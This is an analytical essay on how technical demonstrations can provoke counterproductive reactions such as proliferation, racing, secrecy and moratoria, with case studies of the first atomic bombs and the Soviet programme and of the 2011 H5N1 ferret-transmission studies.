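# Counterproductive policy reactions to technical demonstrations

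## What makes a reaction to a demonstration counterproductive

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb hoped its existence would persuade governments to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet government responded on 20 August 1945 with a decree that put its own bomb project on an emergency footing.

In the history of several technologies, researchers, companies and governments have shown that something can be done, or that it is dangerous, and expected agreement, investment or care to follow. Sometimes the result was instead a rival weapons programme, a faster race, secrecy or a ban. Social scientists have studied parts of this problem as perverse effects, international relations specialists as the security dilemma, and philosophers and biosecurity researchers as information hazards.

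### Terms

A demonstration is a public or semi-public showing that something can be done, such as a weapons test, a laboratory experiment, a published result or a product release. The intended response is what the demonstrators said at the time that they wanted others to do. A reaction is counterproductive if the demonstration helped to cause it and it worked against the demonstrators' stated aim.

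The economist Albert Hirschman drew a similar line for social reforms. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), he reserved the term "perverse effect" for an attempt to push society in one direction that moves it in the opposite direction. A reform that falls short of its goal or has unexpected drawbacks does not qualify. He also distinguished the perverse effect from futility, where nothing of substance changes. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) states the test in a form that also applies to reactions to demonstrations: a perverse measure worsens the problem it was meant to cure.

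In a hypothetical case, engineers show that anyone with a cheap radio can open a common hotel lock, and say they want the manufacturer to repair it. If the manufacturer does nothing, it has ignored them. If it repairs the locks but also sues the engineers, the lawsuit is unwelcome, but the engineers still get the repair they wanted. If burglars copy the method while the locks remain unrepaired, the reaction is counterproductive.

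A reaction is counterproductive if it works against what the demonstrators wanted. Suppose the city bans the lock from hospitals. The ban serves the engineers' aim of safety, even though they never asked for it. If they had been promoting radio-controlled locks, the same ban would have been counterproductive. It might still have been justified, because that depends on the ban's benefits and harms to everyone, not just the demonstrators.

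### Four questions for every case

1. What did the demonstrators say beforehand that they wanted?
2. Who reacted, and were they the intended audience?
3. What was already under way?
4. Did the reaction work against the stated aim?

The word "beforehand" matters because people revise their aims afterwards. A researcher whose experiment led to a ban can say later that the point was always to start a debate. Aims may also be mixed from the start. A company releasing a product may want customers, prestige and calm regulators, and the same reaction can further one of these aims and set back another.

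Knowing which audience reacted helps to locate the mistake. If a parliament responds to a warning with the wrong law, the demonstrators misjudged that audience, but they may never have considered the foreign defence ministry that sees the same warning and orders a copy of the weapon.

The hardest thing to establish is what was already under way before the demonstration. Suppose that in March 2010 country A flies a solar-powered aircraft that stays up for a month. In June, country B announces a programme to build one, and B's aircraft flies in 2014. Newspaper reports suggest that A's flight caused B's programme. But when B later opens its archives, they show that its air ministry approved the project in November 2009, four months before A's flight.

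The archives could still support very different conclusions. If the ministry's 2009 plan put the first flight in 2014, A's demonstration may have changed only the date of the announcement. If the plan put it in 2017, the demonstration may have saved B three years, though cheaper batteries could also explain the gain. And if the ministry was about to cancel the project because its advisers thought such an aircraft impossible, B might never have built one without A's demonstration. The public record is the same in all three cases, but they differ in the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without the demonstration. Nobody can observe that directly, and official explanations are weak evidence of it, because ministers have reason to cite a foreign rival when they want money and to leave it out when they want credit.

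It is easy to make the same mistake with real cases. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites counts of drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels: 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. It also cites press reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly drones. The jump from 5 attacks to 107 came before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and so before the Legion existed. The war may have made cartel pilots better, but it did not start the trend, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the war showed the cartels what drones could do.

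The last of the four questions is whether the reaction worked against the aim. Plausible stories that it did warrant some suspicion. Hirschman argued that critics claim perverse effects far more often than such effects occur. One of his examples was a Colombian law of 1936 meant to turn tenant farmers into owners. Most local accounts said that it had done the reverse, because landowners evicted their tenants to escape it. Hirschman reviewed the historical record and concluded that these accounts had unfairly condemned the law, which had produced several useful results.

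More often, Hirschman thought, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. Compulsory seatbelts may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to raise the total number of deaths. He was optimistic mainly because governments make policy in repeated small steps and can correct a step that backfires. That reason is weaker for demonstrations, since a first demonstration, such as the first test of a bomb, cannot be redone differently. His warning about how appealing it is to say that a policy backfired still applies in full.

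### The existence proof

An existence proof is the bare knowledge that something can be done. Others who have it know that their own efforts can succeed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described how powerful this knowledge is in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954).

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of that book, Wiener compared the scientist to a codebreaker. The most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish, so people who want to frustrate codebreakers mix meaningless messages in with the real ones. A scientist working on an unsolved problem likewise does not know whether there is anything to find. Wiener wrote that the bare fact that atomic explosives existed was "the largest single item of information which we can make public". He thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an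 answer is about halfway to finding it. In his view, the only secret about the bomb that the United States might have kept was that it was possible, and the country had given that secret to every potential enemy.

A demonstration could lead another government to fund a weapon simply by proving that the weapon is possible. Suppose officials think there is a one in five chance that a certain weapon is possible, and are confident that their engineers could build it if it is. The expected return on the money is a fifth of what it would be if they were sure, so they may fund safer projects instead. A successful test abroad would remove the doubt and multiply the expected return by five, even if the country that ran the test shared none of its designs.

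The effect is weaker when a project needs scarce materials and a large industry. Wiener assumed that talent and laboratories were so widespread that others anywhere in the world could repeat the achievement within a few years, which is too strong for such a project. The news also has little effect on people who already believe the thing is possible, from their own calculations or their spies.

### The security dilemma

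A demonstration can also show other countries what the demonstrator could now do to them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of why this causes trouble even between states that want to be left alone. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a navy built to protect a state's shipping can also raid its neighbours' coasts, even if the state says it means no harm.

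Jervis, a political scientist, began with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post, and each hunter prefers a share of the stag to anything else. If one leaves to catch a rabbit, those who stay get nothing, so a hunter who suspects that another may leave has a reason to leave first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would also gain by exploiting the other's trust. The stag hunt is more useful here because it can fail even though nobody in it has bad intentions.

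Planners in such a situation can overlook the option to cooperate. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It favoured building, but did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

The security dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will take another country's alarm as proof of guilt. At the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson's reply to any nation that might feel threatened was the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. People who run technical demonstrations can make the same mistake, because they know why they ran the test but a rival sees only that it worked.

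Jervis also listed conditions that weaken the dilemma. A state can wait and see if it could survive being cheated or if it finds defence easier than attack. But an alarmed reaction to a demonstration is sometimes accurate, and Jervis also warned against too little alarm. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances who needed reassurance.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the argument to artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise, so two governments can see the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. They argue that the mere possibility of a decisive lead could set off an arms race. They think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence,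 meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so.

A state in the lead then has to convince its rival that it will not abuse the lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a signalling problem, because the leader knows whether it would respect the rival's sovereignty but the rival does not. Its games reverse an older model by the political scientist James Fearon, in which a defender tries to show it is willing to fight. A successful test does not help the leader reassure its rival, since it is evidence of ability, not restraint.

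### Information and attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false rumours and faulty data.

Several of Bostrom's subtypes of information hazard apply to demonstrations. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom includes existence proofs in this category. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one already in print. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to search through, and public concern about a particular danger shortens that search.

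A demonstration meant to warn people of a danger can also help attackers, and the better it identifies the worst weakness, the more it helps them. Keeping quiet doesn't fully solve this problem, because clumsy attempts to suppress information also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, which he considers rather dull but which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

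Whether something is a hazard also depends on whose interests are considered. Bostrom notes that when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, this is an information hazard for the criminal but not for the public. Whether a reaction is counterproductive depends on whose interests are considered too, which is one more reason to specify the demonstrators' aim before judging the reaction.

Biologists have tried to turn these ideas into working rules. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise researchers to look for hazards before doing the work, to ask how much the result would help good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. One paragraph of *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately has no citations, because links to dangerous public material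 that seem nearly harmless individually can together put the technical details within everyone's reach. This advice is sensible, but it is mostly about people who might misuse a result, and much less about governments that might overreact to one.

### Four kinds of reaction

The reactions that matter most for the cases are of four kinds:

- proliferation, in which others acquire the capability or start a programme to get it;
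- racing, in which people speed up their work, often at the expense of caution, because they think a rival is ahead or close;
- secrecy, in which governments, companies or journals limit who may learn how the thing works;
- moratoria, which are pauses on a kind of work that researchers agree among themselves or an authority imposes.

One demonstration can produce several of these, from different people. A ministry may start a programme and classify it on the same day.

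"Racing" is a broader term than "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Many prefer "technology race". Prestige can motivate such a race as well as fear. The review cites work on the US-Soviet space race, in which prestige drove much of the competition.

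## The first atomic explosions and the Soviet bomb

The United States set off three atomic bombs in the summer of 1945. It tested the first in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in a test called Trinity, and dropped the others on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Trinity was secret, so most of the world learned from Hiroshima that such a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

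American officials and scientists had several aims for the bomb, and not all of them failed. Soviet documents published since the 1990s show what the Soviet Union was already doing before the Trinity test.

### What the Americans wanted

General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. In April 1945 he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that the bomb should help win the war sooner and save American lives. He added that the United States would be much safer, and world peace more likely, if the country kept its lead in atomic weapons.

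James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July, also hoped to use the bomb to put pressure on Moscow, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb (*David Holloway’s Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Byrnes sat on the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, and at first opposed telling the Soviet Union anything. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, by contrast, thought the West should tell Stalin about the bomb early, so that both sides would see it as a common threat and control it together.

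In a paper he gave President Truman on 21 July, Secretary of War Henry Stimson advised going slowly with any disclosure until the Soviet state gave its citizens more freedom, and looking for ways to use the American head start to bring that about. By September he had changed his mind.

### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued for international control of nuclear weapons in the secret *Franck Report* of 11 June 1945 (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They believed no American monopoly could last, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics and a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. They also argued that a larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because a rival afraid of falling behind might attack first. In their view, only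 an agreement with real inspection would protect American cities, and the way the United States revealed the bomb could decide whether anyone would sign one.

The Franck Report argued that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would be unlikely to trust a later American proposal to abolish such weapons. It suggested exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, which then meant the countries allied against Germany and Japan. America could then say: "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The report did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum.

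According to the report, even a harmless demonstration would be a mistake if the government thought an agreement unlikely, because it would start the race. It would be better to wait and let other countries join "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". This argument relies on the existence proof that Wiener described five years later. But the committee recognized that if the government waited, Congress might not fund work it had never seen succeed, leaks could start the race anyway, and secrecy would itself arouse distrust. The case for a demonstration therefore depended on whether international control was achievable, which the physicists could not know.

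Four other physicists, the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, gave their own advice five days later. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They did not explain in their two pages why a demonstration would fail, but they described what the disagreement was about. Supporters of a demonstration wanted to outlaw atomic weapons. Opponents wanted to save American lives and thought using the bomb would improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon.

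The two groups also had different audiences in mind. Franck's committee was thinking mainly of the governments that would have to sign a treaty, while the Panel was thinking mainly of the Japanese government, which had to be persuaded to surrender. An explosion on an island might have impressed the treaty governments without persuading Japan, so the Panel could be right about Japan without having answered the committee's argument.

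The Panel did share one of the Franck committee's worries. It recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and asking for suggestions on how to cooperate. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the Interim Committee decided on 21 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It agreed only to a limited version of the Panel's recommendation to inform other countries, which was that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon when he met Stalin in July.

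### The Soviet project before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists were studying nuclear chain reactions as early as 1939. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. They relied on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, who had wondered whether to publish it. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most of this work.

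That October a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report, in which British government scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years. The Soviet government did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer who recalled that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future.

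Stalin restarted Soviet uranium research on 28 September 1942. The State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to set up a special laboratory and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist who had been protecting warships against magnetic mines, took charge of the laboratory early in 1943. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists his initial resources, including 20 kilograms of uranium, one gram of radium, two lathes and ten apartments. In 1944 the laboratory had 100 people, including support staff.

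In September 1944, after a month reading about 3,000 pages of new material on the foreign projects, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". In December Beria took over responsibility for the project, which then moved faster. But in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, he and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for the laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed about 1,000 people at the time, perhaps fewer.

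The staff numbers suggest that the decision of 1942 was a relatively modest commitment. For almost three years the Soviet government spent little to keep open the option of building a bomb, while its spies reported that the Americans were spending on an enormous scale. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of this laboratory, nevertheless present the decision as the strategic choice that saved the country.

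### Truman's remark at Potsdam

Truman told Stalin about the weapon on 24 July 1945, at the Allied conference in Potsdam, near Berlin. He waited until the day's session ended, then walked over without his interpreter so that the news would seem unimportant. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wanted to strengthen his bargaining position. He didn't use the word "atomic" or propose any talks, so he did much less than the Panel had recommended.

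No official record of the exchange has turned up, according to the State Department's *Editor’s Note*, and the witnesses disagree about it:

- Truman wrote that Stalin was glad to hear the news and hoped the Americans would make good use of the weapon against Japan.
- Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, reported only a "thank you".
- Stalin's interpreter recalled a nod and no words at all.
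- Winston Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin looked delighted.

Accounts of the conversation disagree on who was there. The notes to the State Department's *Truman–Stalin conversation, 7:30 p.m* record that Truman and Byrnes both said the American interpreter, Charles Bohlen, was part of the conversation, while Bohlen stated categorically that Truman went alone. Gordin, in *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, adds that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, remembered taking part, although nobody else saw him there.

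Soviet agents had reported that a test was due around 10 July. According to editors' notes in a document at the National Security Archive, Beria quite possibly passed this on to Stalin before Stalin left for Potsdam. But several of the Americans concluded that Stalin had not understood, and Truman still insisted in 1959 that Stalin had known nothing.

Three members of the Soviet delegation later wrote that Stalin reacted by saying privately that the Soviet project would have to move faster. One of them, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, took Truman's remark as political blackmail. Gordin concludes that Truman appears to have sped up the Soviet programme.

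That may be right, but it rests on memoirs, and Stalin's actions over the next two weeks do not support it. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him territory and other gains in the Far East if he joined the war against Japan, and he stood to lose them if Japan surrendered first. If he had expected the new weapon to end the war quickly, he would have had strong reason to attack sooner. Holloway points out that Stalin left the date of his attack unchanged after Potsdam and brought it forward by 48 hours after Hiroshima.

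### The decree of 20 August 1945

On 8 August Stalin met the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. According to the American record in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, Stalin admitted that Soviet scientists had also tried to make such a bomb but had not succeeded. When Harriman spoke of peaceful uses, Stalin agreed but said the secret would have to be well kept.

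Twelve days later he signed a decree in which the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up three bodies:

- a Special Committee of nine people under Beria, to supervise everything from the search for uranium to the production of a bomb. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were its two physicists;
- a Technical Council of eleven, most of them scientists, to examine research plans and designs;
- a First Main Directorate to run the laboratories, design offices and factories. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as head of the munitions industry to lead it.

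The State Defense Committee, which had asked in 1942 whether a bomb was possible, now ordered one. Beria's committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the new directorate should take over. The directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and no outside organisation could ask about its work without special permission. Beria also took control of all foreign intelligence on the subject.

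Stalin repeated the message in person on 25 January 1946. Kurchatov (1946), in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, recorded that Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest path. Stalin also promised the scientists cars and country houses. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined much of the European part of the country.

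By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the project, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany. More than 100,000 were mining or prospecting in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants.

Historians disagree about what Stalin feared. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Soviet leaders thought it obvious that their country would probably be the next target. Holloway thinks that Stalin did not expect a war soon. The Americans were demobilising, and Stalin himself predicted another great war in twenty or thirty years. Spies also told him how few bombs the Americans had (nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, according to Carnegie Quarterly). In this view, Stalin mainly feared that the United States would use its monopoly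 to dictate the peace settlement. The evidence favours Holloway, since Stalin took a hard line over Germany and Eastern Europe before he had a bomb, which would have been reckless if he had expected an attack.

Byrnes had expected the bomb to make Moscow more pliable, but it had the opposite effect. Stalin decided that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure, and accused Molotov of being too soft on the West. The hope that the bomb would end the war turned out better. Japan surrendered within days of Nagasaki and the Soviet attack, although historians still argue about which of the two mattered more.

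The scientists' hopes are harder to judge. Franck's committee never got the demonstration it asked for. The Panel got the military use it preferred, but not the frank approach to Moscow it had also recommended, and international relations did not improve as it had hoped.

### What Trinity, Hiroshima, the spies and the Smyth Report each added

The bombing of Hiroshima convinced Soviet leaders that the atomic bomb worked and mattered politically, so they gave their own bomb project money, factories and labour. The bombing gave Soviet engineers almost no technical help.

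Trinity helped the Soviet bomb project mainly by giving it a tested design to copy. In June 1946, the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) approved a plan in which the first Soviet bomb was an analogue of the one exploded in New Mexico. Khariton, the Soviet bomb's chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They could copy it only because of espionage, above all by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at the American weapons laboratory. But the drawings were much more useful once the Americans had shown that the design worked.

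Estimates differ on how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. Kovalchuk and colleagues put it at about a year, though they have an obvious interest in the reputation of Soviet physics. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of two or three years.

The Soviet government had drawings from its spies, but in August 1945 it did not know where it would get enough uranium. That spring, Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit the spies with saving the same amount of time.

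On 12 August 1945 the United States also published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report, as it is now known, described how the Americans had made bomb material but left out the design of the bomb. A Russian edition of about 30,000 copies followed early in 1946. The report probably had little to do with Stalin's decision, because it came out only eight days before the decree and Kurchatov already had better information. It was probably more useful to the many engineers who had no access to the secret files. Anyone could discuss it openly, whereas Kurchatov could not reveal the source of his ideas to his colleagues, who credited him with remarkable intuition.

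An American demonstration also helped the Soviet Union check its own bomb. In July 1946, in Operation Crossroads, the US Navy set off two atomic bombs among old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The United States invited each country in the United Nations talks on atomic energy to send two observers, and one of the Soviet observers was the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov. In August 1949 Soviet officials placed him a few kilometres from their own test. Shortly after the explosion Beria drove up and asked him whether it had looked like the 1946 explosions. Meshcheryakov told this story to Holloway, who takes it as a sign of how little Beria trusted his scientists.

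### Would the Soviet Union have built the bomb anyway?

The Soviet Union would almost certainly have built an atomic bomb without the American explosions, but later. Its project began nearly three years before Trinity, and the explosions increased the project's priority and scale.

The main rival explanation for the change is the end of the war in Europe, which freed people and factories for other uses. But Beria and Kurchatov requested only 400 people in May, the month Germany surrendered. The decree came just three months later, and a larger request might have followed in time, but nothing in the May plans pointed to a programme on the scale that Stalin ordered in August.

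The same leaders behaved the same way with the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists told Beria that such a weapon was probably possible and recommended going ahead. He did nothing until Truman announced, at the end of January 1950, that the United States would build one. Beria then immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Beria had been busy with the first Soviet atomic test, which explains part of the delay, but he waited another five months after that test ended in late August.

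Soviet officials paid little attention to the hydrogen device of about ten megatons that the United States exploded in November 1952, because they did not learn how powerful it had been. By the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris from American tests. That year's explosions, whose size the leadership knew, seem to have prompted the work that led to a Soviet weapon of comparable design in November 1955.

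All this makes the Franck committee's argument for delay stronger than it first appears. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project, which weakens the argument, but Soviet leaders had held good reports since October 1941 and had not believed them enough to spend much. If the American bomb had stayed secret, they might have remained unconvinced for longer. Nobody can say how much longer, since Fuchs and others would have gone on reporting, and each successful test would have made their reports harder to dismiss. The estimate of 1951 or 1952 does not settle the question either, because it assumes there were no spies but still assumes that Hiroshima was bombed.

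A demonstration on a barren island would have given up this advantage in exchange for a better chance of trust. Crossroads was similar to what Franck's committee had proposed, with foreign observers watching an explosion on a remote atoll while their governments discussed control. It did not produce an agreement, but it took place after Hiroshima, when the Soviet programme was already at full speed and the United States was testing weapons it meant to keep. It is therefore weak evidence of what the same event might have done in June 1945.

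Whether the Soviet bomb did more harm than good is a separate question. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, continued to believe that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. The evidence against his view includes the roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons that existed by the mid-1980s and an early American war plan that its planners calculated could have killed about 600 million people. No nuclear war took place, but Holloway thinks the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to one.

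### Would telling Stalin plainly have helped?

Holloway began his research sharing Bohr's view that openness could have led to international control, but later abandoned it. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman told him. But he told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that a plain statement at Potsdam might have made later relations somewhat less bitter. Truman could have said that both countries were working on the bomb, that the United States meant to use it on Japan, and that the two countries would have to discuss how to handle it after the war.

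The evidence for the first half of this view is good. Stalin objected to an American monopoly, and no wording at Potsdam would have ended it. The Soviet project was also already running, and Stalin himself had signed papers expanding it.

The second half is more doubtful. In its favour, Stalin could have checked a plain statement against what his spies had told him and found it true, which would have been some evidence of good faith. Truman's vague remark had the opposite effect, because Stalin could tell how much Truman was leaving out. Against it, a reassurance from the stronger side in a security dilemma also reminds the weaker side of its weakness. Zhukov heard even the vague remark as blackmail, and Holloway himself concedes that Stalin might have taken a fuller one as a threat.

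Candour at Potsdam could have helped only if someone had followed it up. Holloway found no substantive discussion of the bomb between Washington and Moscow from Hiroshima until the United Nations talks opened in June 1946. Byrnes went to Moscow in December 1945, but only to arrange for a commission to hold those talks.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Several people tried to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The correct answer was August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

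| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | three or four years after the first American demonstration |
| General Groves | 1945 | up to twenty years |
| Stimson | September 1945 | between four and twenty years |
| Kurchatov | his first schedule | 1947 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Franck committee's forecast was the closest, partly by luck. The committee reasoned that Soviet physicists could repeat the American work within a few years, and it made no allowance for a stolen design. Without the spies, its forecast would probably have been two or three years too early. It also expected rivals to need eight or ten years to catch up. That was too short for the number of weapons, since the Soviet stockpile in 1954 was only about a tenth the size of the American one. The estimate was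 nearly right for weapon design, because the Soviet Union tested its hydrogen bomb in November 1955, just over ten years after Trinity.

Groves relied heavily on American control of uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium, and he assumed there was little more to find. Franck's committee had warned against relying on this, noting that Soviet influence reached beyond Soviet borders. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in their occupation zone in Germany.

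The American intelligence analysts had much more evidence than the Chicago scientists, but their forecasts were less accurate. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, they repeated the dates in the table. The Soviet bomb shocked Americans by coming so early, although it was two years behind Moscow's schedule and Beria had already had to explain the missed deadlines to Stalin.

Stimson cared less about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb than about its frame of mind when it did. On 11 September 1945, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) warned that if the United States went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviet Union would grow more suspicious and work harder to build a bomb. He expected a secret and rather desperate arms race. He proposed that the United States, with British support,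 offer directly to Moscow to stop making and improving bombs and to impound those it had, if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. He accepted that this might let the Soviet Union get a bomb a little sooner, but thought the risk worth taking. Patterson supported him in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

Stimson was right about the distrust and the secret race, but it is much less clear whether his offer could have stopped the race. He wrote that there was evidence that Soviet work might already have begun, and Stalin had signed the decree three weeks earlier. Stimson had also warned that Moscow would not take a proposal seriously if it came out of a debate among many nations, but when negotiations opened in June 1946, they were held in a United Nations commission.

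## The 2011 bird flu transmission studies

In 2011 two groups of virologists showed that the H5N1 bird flu virus could change in ways that let it spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Both wanted governments to prepare for a natural pandemic, but much of the response concerned the laboratories and the two unpublished papers.

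The people who reacted were mostly the researchers' own funders, advisers, editors and colleagues, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for the work. Unlike in 1945, no rival power was involved.

### What the studies showed

H5N1 rarely infects people, but it kills many of those it does infect. Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus (2012), in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*, counted 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases up to January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Most of these people caught the virus from birds.

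Flu researchers had disagreed for years about whether H5N1 could ever start a pandemic. Some thought the risk was low because no virus of its type was known to have started one. The two studies showed for the first time that the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. They could not settle the disagreement, because a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people, and nobody can test that on people. Experts who met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 concluded that relatively few genetic changes were enough to make the virus airborne. They said such changes could occur in nature, but the studies did not estimate how likely that was.

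Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, according to *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier's virus was closer to the deadly natural strain and caused more alarm.

### What the researchers wanted

Fouchier's group argued that if H5N1 could become airborne with few changes and stay deadly, governments should stop assuming that it could not and revise their pandemic plans to allow for many more hospital patients and deaths. The group also wanted warning signs in wild bird viruses to trigger stronger control measures, and developers to test vaccines and drugs against the kind of virus most likely to cause a pandemic. It complained that some countries did not stamp out poultry outbreaks urgently enough, partly because scientists gave them inconsistent advice.

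Kawaoka similarly called for more H5 vaccine and for stockpiles of antiviral drugs, according to WATTAgNet's *Continued H5N1 research vital to preventing pandemics*. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison news release, he said that if monitoring found strains with more of the key changes, vaccine developers should prioritize them.

The researchers made these statements after the criticism had begun and could have tailored them to answer it, but earlier events suggest they did not. Fouchier's group had won its NIH contract under a programme meant to support the US government's pandemic plan. In September 2011 Fouchier described the results, without all the details, at a flu conference in Malta, and the group says it did this to inform policymakers as well as scientists.

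The work had also passed several reviews. The Dutch environment ministry gave it a permit in 2007, after its advisers judged the risk to people negligible, and American inspectors found no shortcomings in the laboratory in February 2011. The reviewers assessed whether the group could do the work safely, and the argument over publishing the results began only after the manuscripts were written.

### The advice to redact

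On 20 December 2011 the US government announced that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, had recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes the announcement and other official statements.

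The board unanimously recommended that the journals withhold details, which it had never done before. In 2005 it had reviewed papers about the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus and supported open publication. This time, the members wrote that the possible harm was unusually great and that a general warning would let the world start preparing. In Bostrom's terms, they tried to contain the data hazard while accepting an idea hazard.

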